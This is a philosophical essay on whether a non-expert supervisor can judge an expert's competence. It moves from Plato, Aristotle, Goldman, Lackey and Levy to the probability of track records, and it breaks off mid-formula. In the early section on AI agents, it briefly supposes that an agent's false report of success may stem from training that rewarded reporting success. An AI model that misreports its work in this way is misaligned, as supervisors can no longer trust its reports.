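# Whether a supervisor can judge competence in a domain without being an expert in it

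## The question and Plato's argument that only a doctor can test a doctor

A supervisor is anyone who assigns work and then has to decide whether to rely on the result. The work often belongs to a domain, a field of questions or tasks that require special training, and the supervisor often lacks that training. Patients are in this position with surgeons, judges with forensic chemists, and a growing number of office workers with AI systems. Philosophers have long asked whether such non-experts can judge competence at all. Plato made the classic argument that they cannot, and philosophers, economists, psychologists and computer scientists have since looked for ways around it.

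Suppose the director of a small museum wants to put a four-tonne bronze sculpture on an upper floor. She hires a structural engineer, who sends back eleven pages of calculation that end by concluding the floor will hold. She understands the conclusion but can't follow the calculation, and she has to decide by Friday whether to book the crane.

### What the supervisor wants to know

"Is he competent?" could mean three things here. First, the director may be asking how often the engineer is right across all the floors he assesses. This is competence in the strict sense, meaning how reliably someone gives right answers or does sound work in a domain. Grundmann's *Experts* describes experts as the top performers in their domains, whose skill at specific cognitive tasks comes from talent and rigorous training. Because the skill is specific, an engineer can be excellent at assessing steel and mediocre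 at assessing old timber.

She may instead have a second engineer who thinks the floor will collapse, and want to know which of the two is better. Comparing them can be easier than rating either one, because she only needs to find a difference between them, but the comparison can be worthless if both are bad.

Or she may want to know whether this calculation is right. An engineer who is right about 95 floors in 100 is wrong about the other five, and she can't tell from his record whether hers is one of them. One correct verdict is also weak evidence that an engineer is competent, because if most floors are strong enough, an engineer who passes every floor without looking will usually be right.

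Honesty is a separate question from competence. An able engineer may report a danger that does not exist because his brother-in-law sells steel beams, and a sincere engineer may be incompetent. The director suffers either way, but the remedies differ, because removing an engineer's financial interest does not make him better at engineering. Plato makes the same distinction when he describes the false doctor as someone who "pretends or thinks" he knows. A supervisor who looks only for signs of lying will miss the false doctor who believes in his own cures.

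The director could also give the job to an AI agent, an AI system that uses tools (a web browser, a spreadsheet, a program for structural analysis) to carry out tasks of many steps without instructions for each one. Most agents run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to produce more text, including the commands that operate the tools. Such an agent can read the drawings, look up the strength of the timber and write the eleven pages. It is hard to know in advance how well it will do this, for reasons that apply less to the human engineer. Its abilities are uneven. It may complete a difficult analysis and then misread a unit on a drawing, whereas a person who can do the analysis can usually read the drawing. Its success at one task is therefore weaker evidence that it will succeed at a related one. The developer also replaces the underlying model from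 time to time, so a year of good results may have come from a model that is no longer in use. The new model is probably better overall but could still be worse at floors. People disagree about whether "honest" is the right word for such a system, but it still matters in practice whether a false report of success comes from a mistake or from training that rewarded the agent for reporting success.

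### The argument in the *Charmides*

Plato's *Charmides* is a conversation about what temperance is. "Temperance" is W.R.M. Lamb's 1927 translation of the Greek *sôphrosynê*, which is also rendered as "moderation", "self-control" and "sound-mindedness". Critias, one of the speakers, proposes that temperance is knowing oneself. Under questioning, this becomes a "science of science", a knowledge whose only object is knowledge and the lack of it. ("Science" here covers every systematic skill, including building and music.) Whoever had it ought to be the perfect judge of experts. Socrates is unsure that such a thing can exist, but he grants it for the sake of argument and asks what good it would do (169d in the standard page numbering).

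Socrates first argues that a science of science can tell only that one thing is knowledge and another is not, and Critias agrees. But people know health through medicine, harmony through music, and building through the builder's art. Someone who has only the science of science can therefore recognise that a man knows something, but not what he knows (170a–d). He cannot examine the man's claim to know any particular subject, so he cannot tell a doctor from someone who pretends to be one.

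Socrates next considers how the temperate man could test whether someone is a true doctor or a false one (170e–171c). Tsouna (2022), in *The Argument from Benefit*, a chapter of commentary on these pages, notes that the medical word "diagnosis" comes from the verb Plato uses for "tell apart", and thinks he chose it on purpose. Each science is defined by its subject, and the subject of medicine is health and disease. The examiner therefore has to consider cases of health and disease, and ask whether what the doctor says about them is true and what he does about them is right. Critias agrees that nobody could follow up either point without the medical art. A craftsman can recognise only others in his own craft, so the temperate man would have to be a doctor as well as temperate.

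Socrates shows why this matters in the next lines (171d–172a), where he describes the life that Critias had hoped for. If rulers could tell who knows what, themselves included, they would never attempt what they did not know. They would hand it over to people who did know, and they would let those under them do only what they were likely to do rightly. Households and cities would run without error. Tsouna divides the rulers' work into three stages: they find the experts, delegate to them, and make sure that each completes the task. These stages also describe a supervisor's job fairly well. Tsouna reads the passage as a counterfactual thought experiment, since Socrates has just argued that no knowledge of this kind has been found anywhere.

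At 172b Socrates suggests that the science of science might still have a smaller benefit. A person who has it might learn other subjects more easily, and might be better at examining other people in the subjects he has also learned himself. On this view, a general understanding of what knowledge looks like helps an expert judge other experts in his own field, but it cannot replace knowledge of that field.

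### How much the argument proves

Plato's argument relies heavily on the idea, taken from Critias's definition, that knowledge about knowledge has no other content. Tsouna points out that Socrates and Critias treat the science of science as being only about science, and every other science as being only about its own subject, and never consider one that is about both. This leads Socrates to infer, and Critias to accept, the peculiar conclusion that a doctor knows nothing about medicine, because medicine is a science and doctors know only health and disease. Real doctors know a good deal about medicine as a science, such as which findings are shaky and which colleagues are careless. Supervisors also have mixed knowledge, such as some statistics, a sense of what a careful investigation involves, and half-remembered chemistry. Rasmussen (2006), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Plato*, argues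 that the refutation seems to succeed only because it rests on an inadequate model of knowledge, and that Plato meant his readers to notice.

Tsouna reads the argument as a reductio, a demonstration that the definition of temperance leads to absurdity. But the claim that nobody without the medical art could check a doctor's words and acts does not depend on that definition, and Critias simply agrees to it. This claim is the part that troubles the museum director, and it has to be judged separately.

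Plato's argument rests partly on the idea that each domain has its own distinct subject. This is roughly true of medicine in a Greek city, but much expert work mixes domains. The engineer's eleven pages contain an assumption about the weight of the bronze, which the director knows better than he does, and some multiplication that her accountant could redo. It can also be unclear which domain a question belongs to. *Experts in Politics*, Lane's (2024) lecture on Socrates and Aristotle, gives the example of how long schools should stay closed in a pandemic, where doctors and teachers both have a claim to know. And some questions may have no experts who can settle them. *Plato on Democracy and Expertise* describes Renford Bambrough's objection that Plato's comparison of ruling with navigation and medicine assumes experts can settle political questions in the way they settle questions of craft.

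A bigger gap in the argument is its assumption that the only way to test a doctor is directly, by asking whether his statements and treatments are right. A non-expert could also ask who trained him, what became of his earlier patients, or whether other doctors send their own children to him, all without judging the medicine himself. A defender of Plato could reasonably reply that the doctor's teachers and colleagues are useful witnesses only because they have judged his medicine directly, so the non-expert is relying on their test and has to decide whether to trust them. Patients' recoveries look more promising because a layman can see them for himself, but whether the treatment caused them is again a medical question.

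Tsouna narrows the claim that only a doctor can spot a charlatan. Laypeople do judge physicians on ordinary empirical grounds, rightly or wrongly, but Plato's speakers are concerned with reliable judgement based on expertise. In that sense, she thinks, the claim is defensible and may well be true. This seems the right reading, and it makes the conclusion much less troubling. The museum director needs reasons good enough to act on, not an engineer's knowledge that the floor will hold. The *Charmides* does not settle whether non-experts can have such reasons, or how good those reasons are, a question the philosopher Alvin Goldman revived in 2001.

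The principle also raises a problem for Socrates, who spent his life examining people who claimed to know about virtue while he denied knowing anything about it himself. Tsouna points out that if testing a doctor requires knowledge of medicine, testing a self-styled expert in virtue should require knowledge of virtue. Henry (2023), in *Socrates the Expert*, replies that Socrates was an expert in recognising experts, and that Plato's dialogues contain a procedure for it. Lane describes Socrates' method more modestly, as a search for self-contradiction. Someone who cannot defend an account of his own subject when it conflicts with other things he accepts is probably not an expert. The questioner needs little knowledge of the subject to apply this test, but passing it does not establish expertise, because a quack's views may also be consistent.

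### Plato's own tests, and his warning

In the *Laches*, Plato has Socrates recommend the indirect tests that the *Charmides* leaves out. Two fathers ask two generals, Nicias and Laches, whether their sons should learn to fight in armour. The generals disagree, so the fathers ask Socrates for the casting vote. He replies that they should decide such a question by knowledge, not by numbers, and that one man who has trained under a good master should outweigh everyone else present (184d–e).

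Socrates first suggests that the fathers look for that man by asking who has had good teachers. Laches objects that some people become skilled without any. Socrates agrees, but adds that nobody should believe such people unless they can show some work well carried out, "not in one only, but several cases" (185e). Anyone present who claims to have had a teacher should therefore name him, and the teacher should be a good man with a record of improving the young. Anyone who claims to be self-taught should point to particular people, Athenians or strangers, slave or free, who by general agreement owe their goodness to him. Socrates also warns the two generals that, if they have never educated anyone before, they would be experimenting on their own sons and their friends' children, like a beginner at pottery who starts with a wine-jar when he should start with something small.

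Laches has already used such tests on the men who teach armoured fighting. None of them, he says, has ever distinguished himself in war. He once watched one of them, Stesilaus, fight at sea with his own invention, a scythe fixed to a spear. It caught in the rigging of a passing ship, and Stesilaus ran along his deck holding on to the end of it while both crews laughed. Laches has also noticed that these teachers never perform in Sparta, where people care about war more than anything and would pay handsomely for a real advantage in it. They prefer audiences who admit to being second-rate at fighting, whereas a good tragic poet comes straight to Athens. Laches is a general and can judge a weapon as an expert, but someone with no military skill could also notice that these teachers avoid the people best able to judge them.

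Lane sets out four criteria for recognising an expert that she finds in both Socrates and Goldman: arguments open to testing, agreement among experts, recognition by other experts, and a record of success. Her account of Socrates draws on LaBarge's *Socrates and the Recognition of Experts* (1997). Socrates also has a criterion that Goldman lacks, the ability to teach the skill to someone else. Lane observes that Plato is inconsistent about who may use the criteria. Socrates sometimes holds that only other experts can apply them, and sometimes applies them himself. The tests in the *Laches* show why both attitudes are tempting. Checking whether a candidate had good teachers requires knowing who is a good teacher. Checking whether he has carried out several works well helps only if the fathers can recognise a well-made work, and the same difficulty affects any attempt to check finished work.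 Both tests have the advantage of relying on events from before the conversation, which the candidate cannot alter by talking.

In Plato's *Gorgias* (Lamb's 1925 translation), the danger is that a good speaker can be more convincing than an expert. Gorgias, a famous teacher of rhetoric, says he has often visited patients with his brother and other doctors, and persuaded them to accept medicine or surgery when the doctor could not. He adds that if an orator and a doctor competed in speeches before any city's Assembly for the post of public physician, the doctor would get nowhere (456b–c). Socrates infers that the orator is more convincing than the doctor only to people who do not know about health (459a–c in the Perseus text). To persuade them better than a doctor can, the orator does not need to learn medicine, only some device that makes him appear to know.

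The director's second question is which of two candidates is better, and Gorgias's answer implies that a non-expert can do systematically worse than guessing, which would pick the doctor half the time. The only evidence for this is a rhetorician's boast about his own trade, and the bedside story counts against it, since there Gorgias used his eloquence to support the doctor's treatment. Still, the mechanism is believable. When a judge cannot see competence and has to rely on a sign of it, such as eloquence, a candidate can improve the sign without becoming more competent. Someone who has spent years practising speeches will speak better than someone who has spent them practising medicine. A language model has learned from the writing of people who knew their subjects, and it can produce a fluent, orderly explanation for a wrong answer about as easily as for a right one. A director who chose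 between the engineer's report and the agent's by the quality of their explanations would be in the same position as the Assembly.

### Aristotle's reply

Aristotle took up the doctor example a generation later, in a chapter of the *Politics* (III.11) about whether ordinary citizens should elect officials and hold them to account. He states the case against them in Plato's terms: doctors should answer to doctors, and other experts to their peers. One of his reasons for doubting this is that "doctor" covers several kinds of people: the ordinary practitioner, the master of the art, and the person with a general education in medicine who does not practise. Lane takes him to imply that someone at any of these levels can judge even the best doctor, and compares a gymnastics judge who never reached the standard of the gymnasts. The judge in that comparison has had training, so the argument still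 requires anyone who judges doctors to have learned some medicine, though that is much easier than becoming a doctor.

Aristotle's other, more radical reason, given in the *Politics*, is that in some arts the maker is neither the only judge of the work nor the best one. A householder judges a house better than its builder, a steersman judges a tiller better than the man who made it, and the host of a feast judges it better than the cook. Plato's examiner had to judge whether a doctor's words and acts were right by the standards of medicine, whereas the householder judges whether the house is good to live in, and he has better evidence of that than the builder because he lives there.

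Aristotle limits the claim to arts whose products people can understand without practising the art. The steersman is an expert in steering, so when he judges a tiller, one specialist is judging another's product where their fields meet. The householder is a better model of a lay supervisor. He can judge whatever shows up in use, such as draughts, a smoking hearth or a badly placed staircase, but he cannot see that a beam will fail in thirty years. The host can tell that the fish is delicious, but won't know until the next day whether it was fresh. Patients are even less able to judge medicine, since one who feels better might have recovered anyway, and one who feels worse may have had the right treatment for an incurable illness.

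Users can therefore judge a thing well when it serves their own purpose and its failures show in ordinary use, early enough and with little enough loss for them to act. The museum director uses floors and can tell a good one from one that creaks. But to answer the question she put to the engineer through use alone, she would have to install the bronze and wait.

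## What reasons a non-expert can have for trusting an expert

The museum director could rely on her engineer's calculation without understanding it, provided she had good reason to think that he understood it. The philosopher John Hardwig built an account of rational belief on this idea in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He begins with things he believes although other people have the evidence and he doesn't, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because its carburettor needs rebuilding. A layman has not carried out the expert's inquiry and may never be able to. He can't assess the expert's findings and may not even understand them, but he can still have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons. Hardwig thinks this is enough to make the layman's belief rational, because otherwise people would become less rational the more their society knew.

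Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself. A patient who reads up on his illness and then diagnoses himself is replacing a doctor's tested opinion with his own crude one.

Hardwig says much less about how the layman finds out that the expert has good reasons. A few questions may expose the more obvious quacks, but anyone who suspects a doctor of incompetence would generally need to know what doctors know to be sure, as the *Charmides* also concludes. The layman can ask other doctors, though he then depends on them too. Hardwig argues that even a lesser expert's opinion will be better than the layman's own. That is true only if the person the layman relies on is an expert of some kind, and Gorgias boasted that an Assembly would choose someone who was not. Hardwig discusses the patient whose doctors disagree only in a footnote, where he calls the patient's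 choice an "excruciating practical problem".

He also claims that reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for what the expert says. On this view, learning that a good engineer has approved the floor does not strengthen the case for it, because the strength of that case depends on the calculation. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* argues against this "no-evidence thesis". The disagreement seems to me partly about whose evidence is in question. The approval adds little for a second engineer who has worked through all eleven pages of the calculation, but it gives the director, who has to decide without having done so, more reason to believe that the floor will hold.

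Scientists, like laypeople, have to trust experts. Rolin's *Trust in Science* cites Hardwig's *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991) for the point that gathering and analysing evidence often takes more time or money than one scientist has. Members of a research team therefore rely on results they did not produce, which may come from specialities they do not share. Hardwig's paper adds that such trust must be "at least partially blind". Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) objects to the word "blind" because it suggests that a layperson cannot be rationally justified in trusting anyone.

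### Believing what one is told

Some philosophers think that a hearer can trust a speaker without first having reasons to. Tyler Burge argued in 1993 that people are entitled to accept whatever others present to them as true, if they understand it and have no stronger reason to reject it. He did not base this entitlement on experience of how often speakers are right. Richard Foley argued in 1994 that it is reasonable to let other people's opinions influence us even when we know nothing special about their reliability. Such views are attractive because hardly anyone seems to have checked enough testimony to infer that most of it is true. Goldman is not sure that people have so little evidence. A small child who hears "cat" can usually see the cat, and can see that the speaker sees it too, so she may collect good evidence early on that people talk about things they are in a position to know.

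Goldman leaves that question open because the default entitlement to believe a speaker settles very little. If a passer-by states a sophisticated mathematical proposition, whether the hearer should believe it depends on whether the passer-by is a mathematics professor she knows or a nine-year-old. Similarly, a driver resting in his parked car with his eyes closed has some reason to believe somebody nearby who is describing the passing traffic, but he loses that reason if he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

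When two experts contradict each other, the default doesn't help. The director would be as entitled to believe the engineer who approves the floor as the one who condemns it, but she can't believe both. To choose between them, she has to learn something about the engineers or about what other people think.

### Goldman's novice and two experts

Goldman calls the problem of choosing between two disagreeing experts the novice/2-expert problem. The novice lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before she has to decide. A scientist can judge a colleague by comparing the colleague's answers with his own, but the novice has no answers she would trust enough to use this way. Goldman compares her to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree. The juror did not see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is.

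Goldman defines expertise in terms of true belief. An expert has more true beliefs in a domain than most people, fewer false ones, or both. She must also have a substantial number of true beliefs, since being slightly less wrong than most people is not enough. Grundmann gives the example of the phrenologist Franz Gall, who was never an expert on character because the shape of a skull does not reveal it. An expert must also have the skill to use what she knows to answer new questions correctly. Goldman allows a weaker sense of "expert" for someone who knows all the evidence and everyone's opinion of it but is largely wrong about the main questions. A novice could easily mistake such a person for an expert in the strong sense, since both can discuss the literature fluently.

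Critics have found problems with the definition. Croce, in *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, describes a herbalist who suspends judgement about everything in conventional medicine. She therefore has fewer false beliefs about an experimental cancer drug than the oncologists testing it, but nobody should consult her about it. In 2018 Goldman proposed defining experts by their ability to help laypeople solve problems that the laypeople could not solve alone.

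The choice of definition affects whether an AI system can be an expert. Defining experts by their beliefs invites a dispute about whether AI systems believe anything, which can be avoided by defining experts by the help they can give. Grundmann requires an expert to be able to reason well from the evidence in the domain. He imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but can get an instant answer to any question from a friend who is a world-famous mathematician. Grundmann denies that Max is an expert. This may not matter to a supervisor who only wants the answer, as long as the friend is available, but it should matter more if she wants to predict how Max will do without him. A language model that reproduces a solution from its training data is in a similar position to Max.

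Goldman answers Hardwig by separating two sets of reasons. The novice usually lacks most of the expert's reasons R for her conclusion, but may have reasons R\* for thinking that R are good, or better than a rival expert's reasons. Hardwig's formula, good reasons to believe that someone has good reasons, already allows for R\*. Hardwig and Goldman differ mainly over how much of R\* a novice can get, and whether it is enough to choose between rival experts.

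Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which belong to the domain and which a novice cannot check from her own knowledge. She may not understand the vocabulary, or she may understand the statement but be unable to tell whether it is true. Exoteric statements are those whose truth she can establish. A statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. Goldman's example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. An ordinary person in 2000 could only guess whether this was true, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to tell by looking up. If an astronomer has repeatedly made such predictions and they have come true, a novice can conclude that the astronomer has some way of knowing that other people lack, without learning what it is.

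Goldman lists five sources from which a novice might get R\*:

- The experts' arguments may show that one of them can answer her rival's objections while the rival cannot answer hers.
- Other experts may agree with one side, which counts for more if they reached their opinions separately.
- People who are qualified to rate the two experts may have done so, either directly or by awarding degrees and licences.
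- One of the experts may have an interest or a bias that would distort her judgement.
- The experts may have track records, past answers whose truth the novice can now establish.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best of the five sources, and he uses it to support some of the others. Once a novice has established from their results that a few people are experts, she has grounds for trusting the people they train or recommend. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, point out that Goldman gives no details of how to combine the five sources. If a director's better-qualified engineer also has a brother-in-law in the steel trade, she has to weigh the qualifications against the family connection herself.

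### Replacing one's own judgement or adding to it

If the director has reason to trust an engineer, she could adopt his verdict or add it to whatever else she knows about the floor. Linda Zagzebski, adapting Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, recommends adopting it. Lackey explains in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* that, for Zagzebski, an authority's testimony replaces the hearer's own reasons. The hearer remembers those reasons but stops counting them, much as a driver who accepts the authority of the law stops at a red light without considering how late she is. The hearer is justified in doing this if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working the matter out herself.

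The main argument for this view comes from Raz. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose the engineer judges 95 floors in 100 correctly, the director judges 60 correctly by guessing, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 41 floors in 100, and he will be right on 38 of those. Whenever she overrules him without a special reason for choosing that floor, she has only 3 chances in 41 of being right. Giving his opinion extra weight helps, but if her hunches still sometimes outweigh it, she will do worse than if she had ignored them.

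Lackey replies that, on the same numbers, the director would do better still if she overruled the engineer only when she knew he was wrong, for instance because he had copied down the wrong weight for the bronze. To notice such a mistake, she has to keep using her own information. Zagzebski considers a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, and accepts that such advice could destroy the patient's belief that the doctor is an authority. Lackey answers that the advice looks outrageous only when the patient weighs it against other things he knows, which Zagzebski says he should not do. Lackey also objects that replacement gives no guidance when two authorities disagree, and that Zagzebski would have to call a white supremacist's beliefs rational if she conscientiously judged that her group's leaders were more likely to be right than she was.

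Lackey concludes that an expert is an adviser, whose testimony a layperson should weigh alongside other evidence. She thinks this also makes good experts easier to find, because a layperson who can't tell which expert is more reliable can still tell which one explains clearly, listens and has an open mind. These are excellent qualities in a hospital ethics consultant, one of her examples. They help the museum director much less, because a patient and clear engineer could still persuade her to put a four-tonne bronze on a floor that can't hold it. Lackey does say that an adviser must also be reliable, but the director still has no way to tell whether the engineer is.

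Probability theory gives both positions an exact form. Let H be the claim that the floor will hold, and let P be the director's probabilities. She defers completely to the engineer about H if

P(H | the engineer's probability for H is x) = x,

which means that on learning his probability, and nothing else, she would make it her own. Suppose she expects his report to put the chance that the floor holds at either 99 or 60 per cent, and thinks the higher figure four times as likely. Before she opens the report, her own probability should be 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.60, or about 91 per cent. If she then reads "60 per cent", she moves to 60. The rule makes sense if the engineer is well calibrated, meaning that about 60 in 100 of the floors to which he gives that figure do hold, and if she knows nothing relevant that he has left out. If she also knows that the bronze weighs five tonnes and he assumed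 four, the rule no longer applies, because she has learned his probability and something else. It also does not settle what she should believe if one engineer reports 99 per cent and another 60.

A non-expert can also treat an adviser's verdict as evidence. If a director is 70 per cent confident that a floor is sound, and thinks her engineer approves 95 per cent of sound floors and 20 per cent of weak ones, then by Bayes' theorem his approval should raise her confidence to 0.7 × 0.95 divided by (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.20), or about 92 per cent. If he approved every floor he saw, his approval would leave her confidence at 70 per cent. To use the theorem she needs an estimate of how often he approves weak floors, and to defer to him completely she needs to know that he is calibrated. Both are facts about his competence, so she has to judge it either way.

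Grundmann argues for deferring to experts within their domain. He holds that someone who recognises an expert gains a reason to believe what the expert says and a reason to distrust any of her own reasoning that conflicts with it, since the expert has more evidence and reasons better from it. This seems right for the strength of oak joists, which is the expert's subject, but not for the weight of the sculpture, which is the supervisor's. A supervisor can therefore defer to an expert on his subject and still check his assumptions about hers.

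### Domains with and without an independent test

How much R\* a novice can collect depends heavily on the domain. Lackey quotes Sarah McGrath's observation that people can identify experts most easily when they have an "independent check" on who is getting things right, one that is not itself in serious dispute. McGrath thinks morality has no such check.

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes domains by whether a non-expert can test for success in them. In some domains they can do so directly, as when a car owner who knows nothing about mechanics sees that a repaired car now starts. Other domains have no such test but connect to one that does. The theory of stress in steel, for example, is used to design bridges, and a non-expert can see whether a bridge stays up. Nguyen calls a domain with neither a test nor such a connection a cognitive island, where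 only someone who already has expertise can evaluate the experts. A person with poor judgement in, say, ethics or poetry may therefore choose a teacher with the same poor judgement, who then makes theirs worse. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber.

A domain can also have a test that catches only one kind of mistake. If the engineer approves a weak floor, the collapse will expose him, but if he condemns a sound one, the museum puts the bronze somewhere else and nobody finds out he was wrong. An engineer who condemned every doubtful floor could have a spotless record while costing his clients a great deal of money.

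### Levy's objection

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that Goldman's sources are good signs of expertise. But he denies that they help people who really don't know whom to trust, because a novice would need expertise to apply them properly in a live dispute.

Levy's main example is climate change. A sceptic with enough practice can answer objections as smoothly as a climatologist. Many sceptics admit that most experts disagree with them, but attribute the consensus to groupthink. A novice can't tell groupthink from scientists' ordinary reliance on one another unless she knows how much a glaciologist, for instance, ought to rely on other people's findings. If she asks third parties to rate the experts, she has to decide which third parties to believe. The temperature record ought to show who has been right, but sceptics claim that scientists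 have manipulated it. Each side accuses the other of financial motives, and many scientists do depend on grants for their salaries.

Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when an expert in one field judges a question in another. Trespassers are usually unreliable, even though they are trained and clever. Levy argues that a novice who decides between two camps of experts is also trespassing, with fewer qualifications, and that philosophers who give her criteria for deciding encourage her to do it.

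Levy thinks people on every side already use Goldman's criteria to extend the trust they have. Someone who trusts the large universities will trust people with degrees from them, and someone who trusts a dissident institute will trust the winners of its prizes. A person who starts with bad sources and applies the criteria conscientiously will therefore end up with more bad sources. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo summarise a research review by Hugo Mercier that fits this view. It found that people already consider a speaker's past performance, access to information and likely diligence, as well as what the majority thinks. They add that people depart from these habits in systematic ways, so reminders may still help. Levy would instead change people's surroundings so that the signs of reliability match actual reliability more closely. He compares this with the trade associations and stock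 exchanges that grew up when buyers could no longer know their sellers personally.

### Where the objection holds

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who also used climate change as her test case, reached a far more hopeful conclusion in 2011. According to Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, she argued that laypeople with internet access and basic research skills can reliably judge whom to believe. They can look up credentials and find out that those who deny human-caused warming avoid peer review and behave irrationally in debate. Levy replies that in long-running disputes, people on both sides have impressive credentials. Frederick Seitz, who helped cast doubt on climate science, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences.

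Johnny Brennan, in a 2020 paper, is hopeful but more cautious. He wants novices to examine how they choose experts so that they can apply the criteria more reliably. This could well stop them from favouring experts whose conclusions they like, but it can't supply missing facts about the experts. Brennan himself asks how a novice could know that William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans are changing the climate, is outside his field. Levy thinks this is even harder because climate science draws on physics.

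Levy argues too quickly when he treats evidence as cancelled because sceptics have a reply to it. Sceptics can say that the journals shut them out, but they may be wrong, and a layperson may reasonably think so. Still, Levy is right that how much the evidence is worth to a layperson depends on how far she already trusts the institutions of science. If those institutions can no longer be trusted, that explains away the credentials, the consensus, the peer review and the published record all at once, so someone who takes this possibility seriously cannot refute it with more evidence of the same kinds.

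That trust can have grounds of its own, however. Most people have seen for themselves that predicted eclipses arrive and aeroplanes stay up. Grundmann reaches a similar position by a different argument. He points out that "agreement among experts" is a circular test for someone who doesn't yet know who the experts are, and proposes that laypeople start from membership of the scientific community, as long as they have no sign that it is breaking its own rules. He gives Lysenkoism, the Soviet doctrine about heredity, as a case where laypeople should have stopped relying on membership. Levy grants that ordinary trust is not groundless. Success in predicting eclipses probably gives only partial support for trusting a contested forecast about sea levels, though how much is still disputed.

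Levy also concedes that a visible record can help a person choose between two mechanics, though he adds that brake pads which work well do not show that the old ones needed replacing. He thinks such cases are of little interest because people quickly settle any dispute that a plain record can settle. The disputes that last are those in which the record is unclear or somebody is trying to obscure it. This explains well why the public argument about climate change has lasted so long, but it is a poor guide to most supervisors' problems. When two engineers disagree about the museum's floor, nobody has yet looked up their earlier projects or asked who pays them, and no industry has spent decades making one of them look respectable, so easy evidence may still be available. Levy's argument holds for old public disputes with organised deception on one side, and for questions such as the full costs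 of a lockdown, where honest experts cannot agree even afterwards on what happened. It is much weaker for a new, private disagreement in a domain where mistakes come to light.

The director can extend her trust in a university or a licensing board to a young engineer she has never met, but an AI agent has no teachers to vouch for it, and its developer has an interest in selling it. Levy observes that a layperson can easily tell ChatGPT working as designed from ChatGPT producing obvious nonsense. That test will miss a wrong load in a fluent structural report, so the director would need to try the agent on floors whose strength is already known.

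## Judging by track record

The museum director can't follow her engineer's calculation, but she can ask him which floors he has approved and telephone the owners to ask how the floors have held up. Goldman thought such a record might be a novice's best evidence, and Socrates told the fathers in the *Laches* to ask for several well-executed works. A layperson can check the results without following the reasoning, as she can check an astronomer's prediction by watching for the eclipse. Neither philosopher worked out how many results a layperson needs, and the number can be surprisingly large.

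### How many results it takes

Suppose a supervisor starts out thinking a worker is equally likely to be someone who gets 90 per cent of his tasks right or someone who gets 80 per cent right. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of 90 per cent by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Each failure halves those odds, because a 90 per cent worker fails half as often. After 74 successes and 8 failures, the odds are 1.125^74 divided by 2^8, or about 24 to 1 in favour of 90 per cent.

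Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition and let her estimate the number of tasks in advance. If the worker really is right 90 per cent of the time, each task adds on average

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.0367

to the logarithm of the odds. (The unit is the nat, from "natural logarithm".) Odds of 20 to 1 require ln 20, or about 3.00 nats, so she will need about 82 tasks on average. If he is in fact an 80 per cent worker, she needs about 67 to reach the same odds the other way.

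The number of tasks she needs to see depends on how much the workers differ in accuracy. By the same arithmetic, she can tell a worker who is right 90 per cent of the time from one who is right half the time after about 8 tasks, but she needs about 960 to tell 99 per cent from 98 per cent. So a short record can expose a quack, but most patients will never see enough results to tell which of two good surgeons is better.

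These figures assume that the tasks are equally hard and that each is an independent test of competence. Real records often break both assumptions. Huang's *Track Records* gives the example of a top scientist who attempts only extremely difficult questions and so has a worse record than less able colleagues. An engineer who approved 82 identical floors on one housing estate has shown little more than that he was right about one design.

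A record also needs a baseline, since most floors would hold regardless of what the engineer said. The director learns more from the engineer's verdicts on doubtful floors, where someone who calculates and someone who approves everything would give different answers.

Often the failure that worries the supervisor has never happened. If the engineer's approvals fail at a rate p, the chance that n of them all hold is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So if 100 approved floors have all held, she can be 95 per cent confident that his failure rate is below about 3 per cent, because a higher rate would produce at least one failure at least 19 times in 20. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, she would need about 3,000 floors without a collapse. She shouldn't count any floor that has never carried its full load.

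### Luck among many candidates

If 1,000 people each call ten tosses of a fair coin, about one will get all ten right, because each has a 1 in 1,024 chance. A supervisor who meets only that person may be impressed. If one of the thousand really could foresee the tosses, the supervisor would expect two perfect records, his and a lucky guesser's, and could not tell which was which. She can find out by asking both for ten more calls, because the guesser has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right again.

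The same thing happens with less extreme records. If a supervisor gives 50 tasks to each of 100 AI agents that are all 80 per cent reliable, there is about an 85 per cent chance that the best of them gets at least 46 right. That agent would look at least 92 per cent reliable, but she should expect it to get only 80 per cent of later tasks right. She therefore has to account for the number of candidates. If she thinks only one applicant in 1,000 is right 90 per cent of the time and the rest are right 80 per cent of the time, she needs about 270 tasks, instead of 82, to reach odds of 20 to 1 that she has found the better one.

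Candidates can also create this problem by choosing which results to show. When an engineer supplies his own list of satisfied clients, the director doesn't know how many other clients he left out.

### Weighting experts by their errors

A supervisor who will face the same kind of question many times can do well without ever deciding which expert is best. Computer scientists call this problem prediction with expert advice. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997) studied it for yes-or-no questions in *How to Use Expert Advice*, making no assumptions about how the correct answers arise. The "experts" can be people, programs or anything else that gives an answer, however unreliable. The supervisor sees all their answers before giving her own, then learns which answer was right.

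In one standard method, the supervisor gives every expert a starting weight of 1 and multiplies an expert's weight by e^−η after each mistake, where η is a small positive number that sets the penalty. To answer a question, she picks an expert at random, with probability proportional to weight, and gives that expert's answer. She picks at random because the guarantee has to hold even in the worst case. If two experts always disagree, one of them is right at least half the time, but with an unlucky series of questions, any fixed rule for choosing between them could pick the wrong one every time.

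With N experts, T questions and the best choice of η, her expected number of mistakes exceeds the best expert's by at most

√(T ln N / 2).

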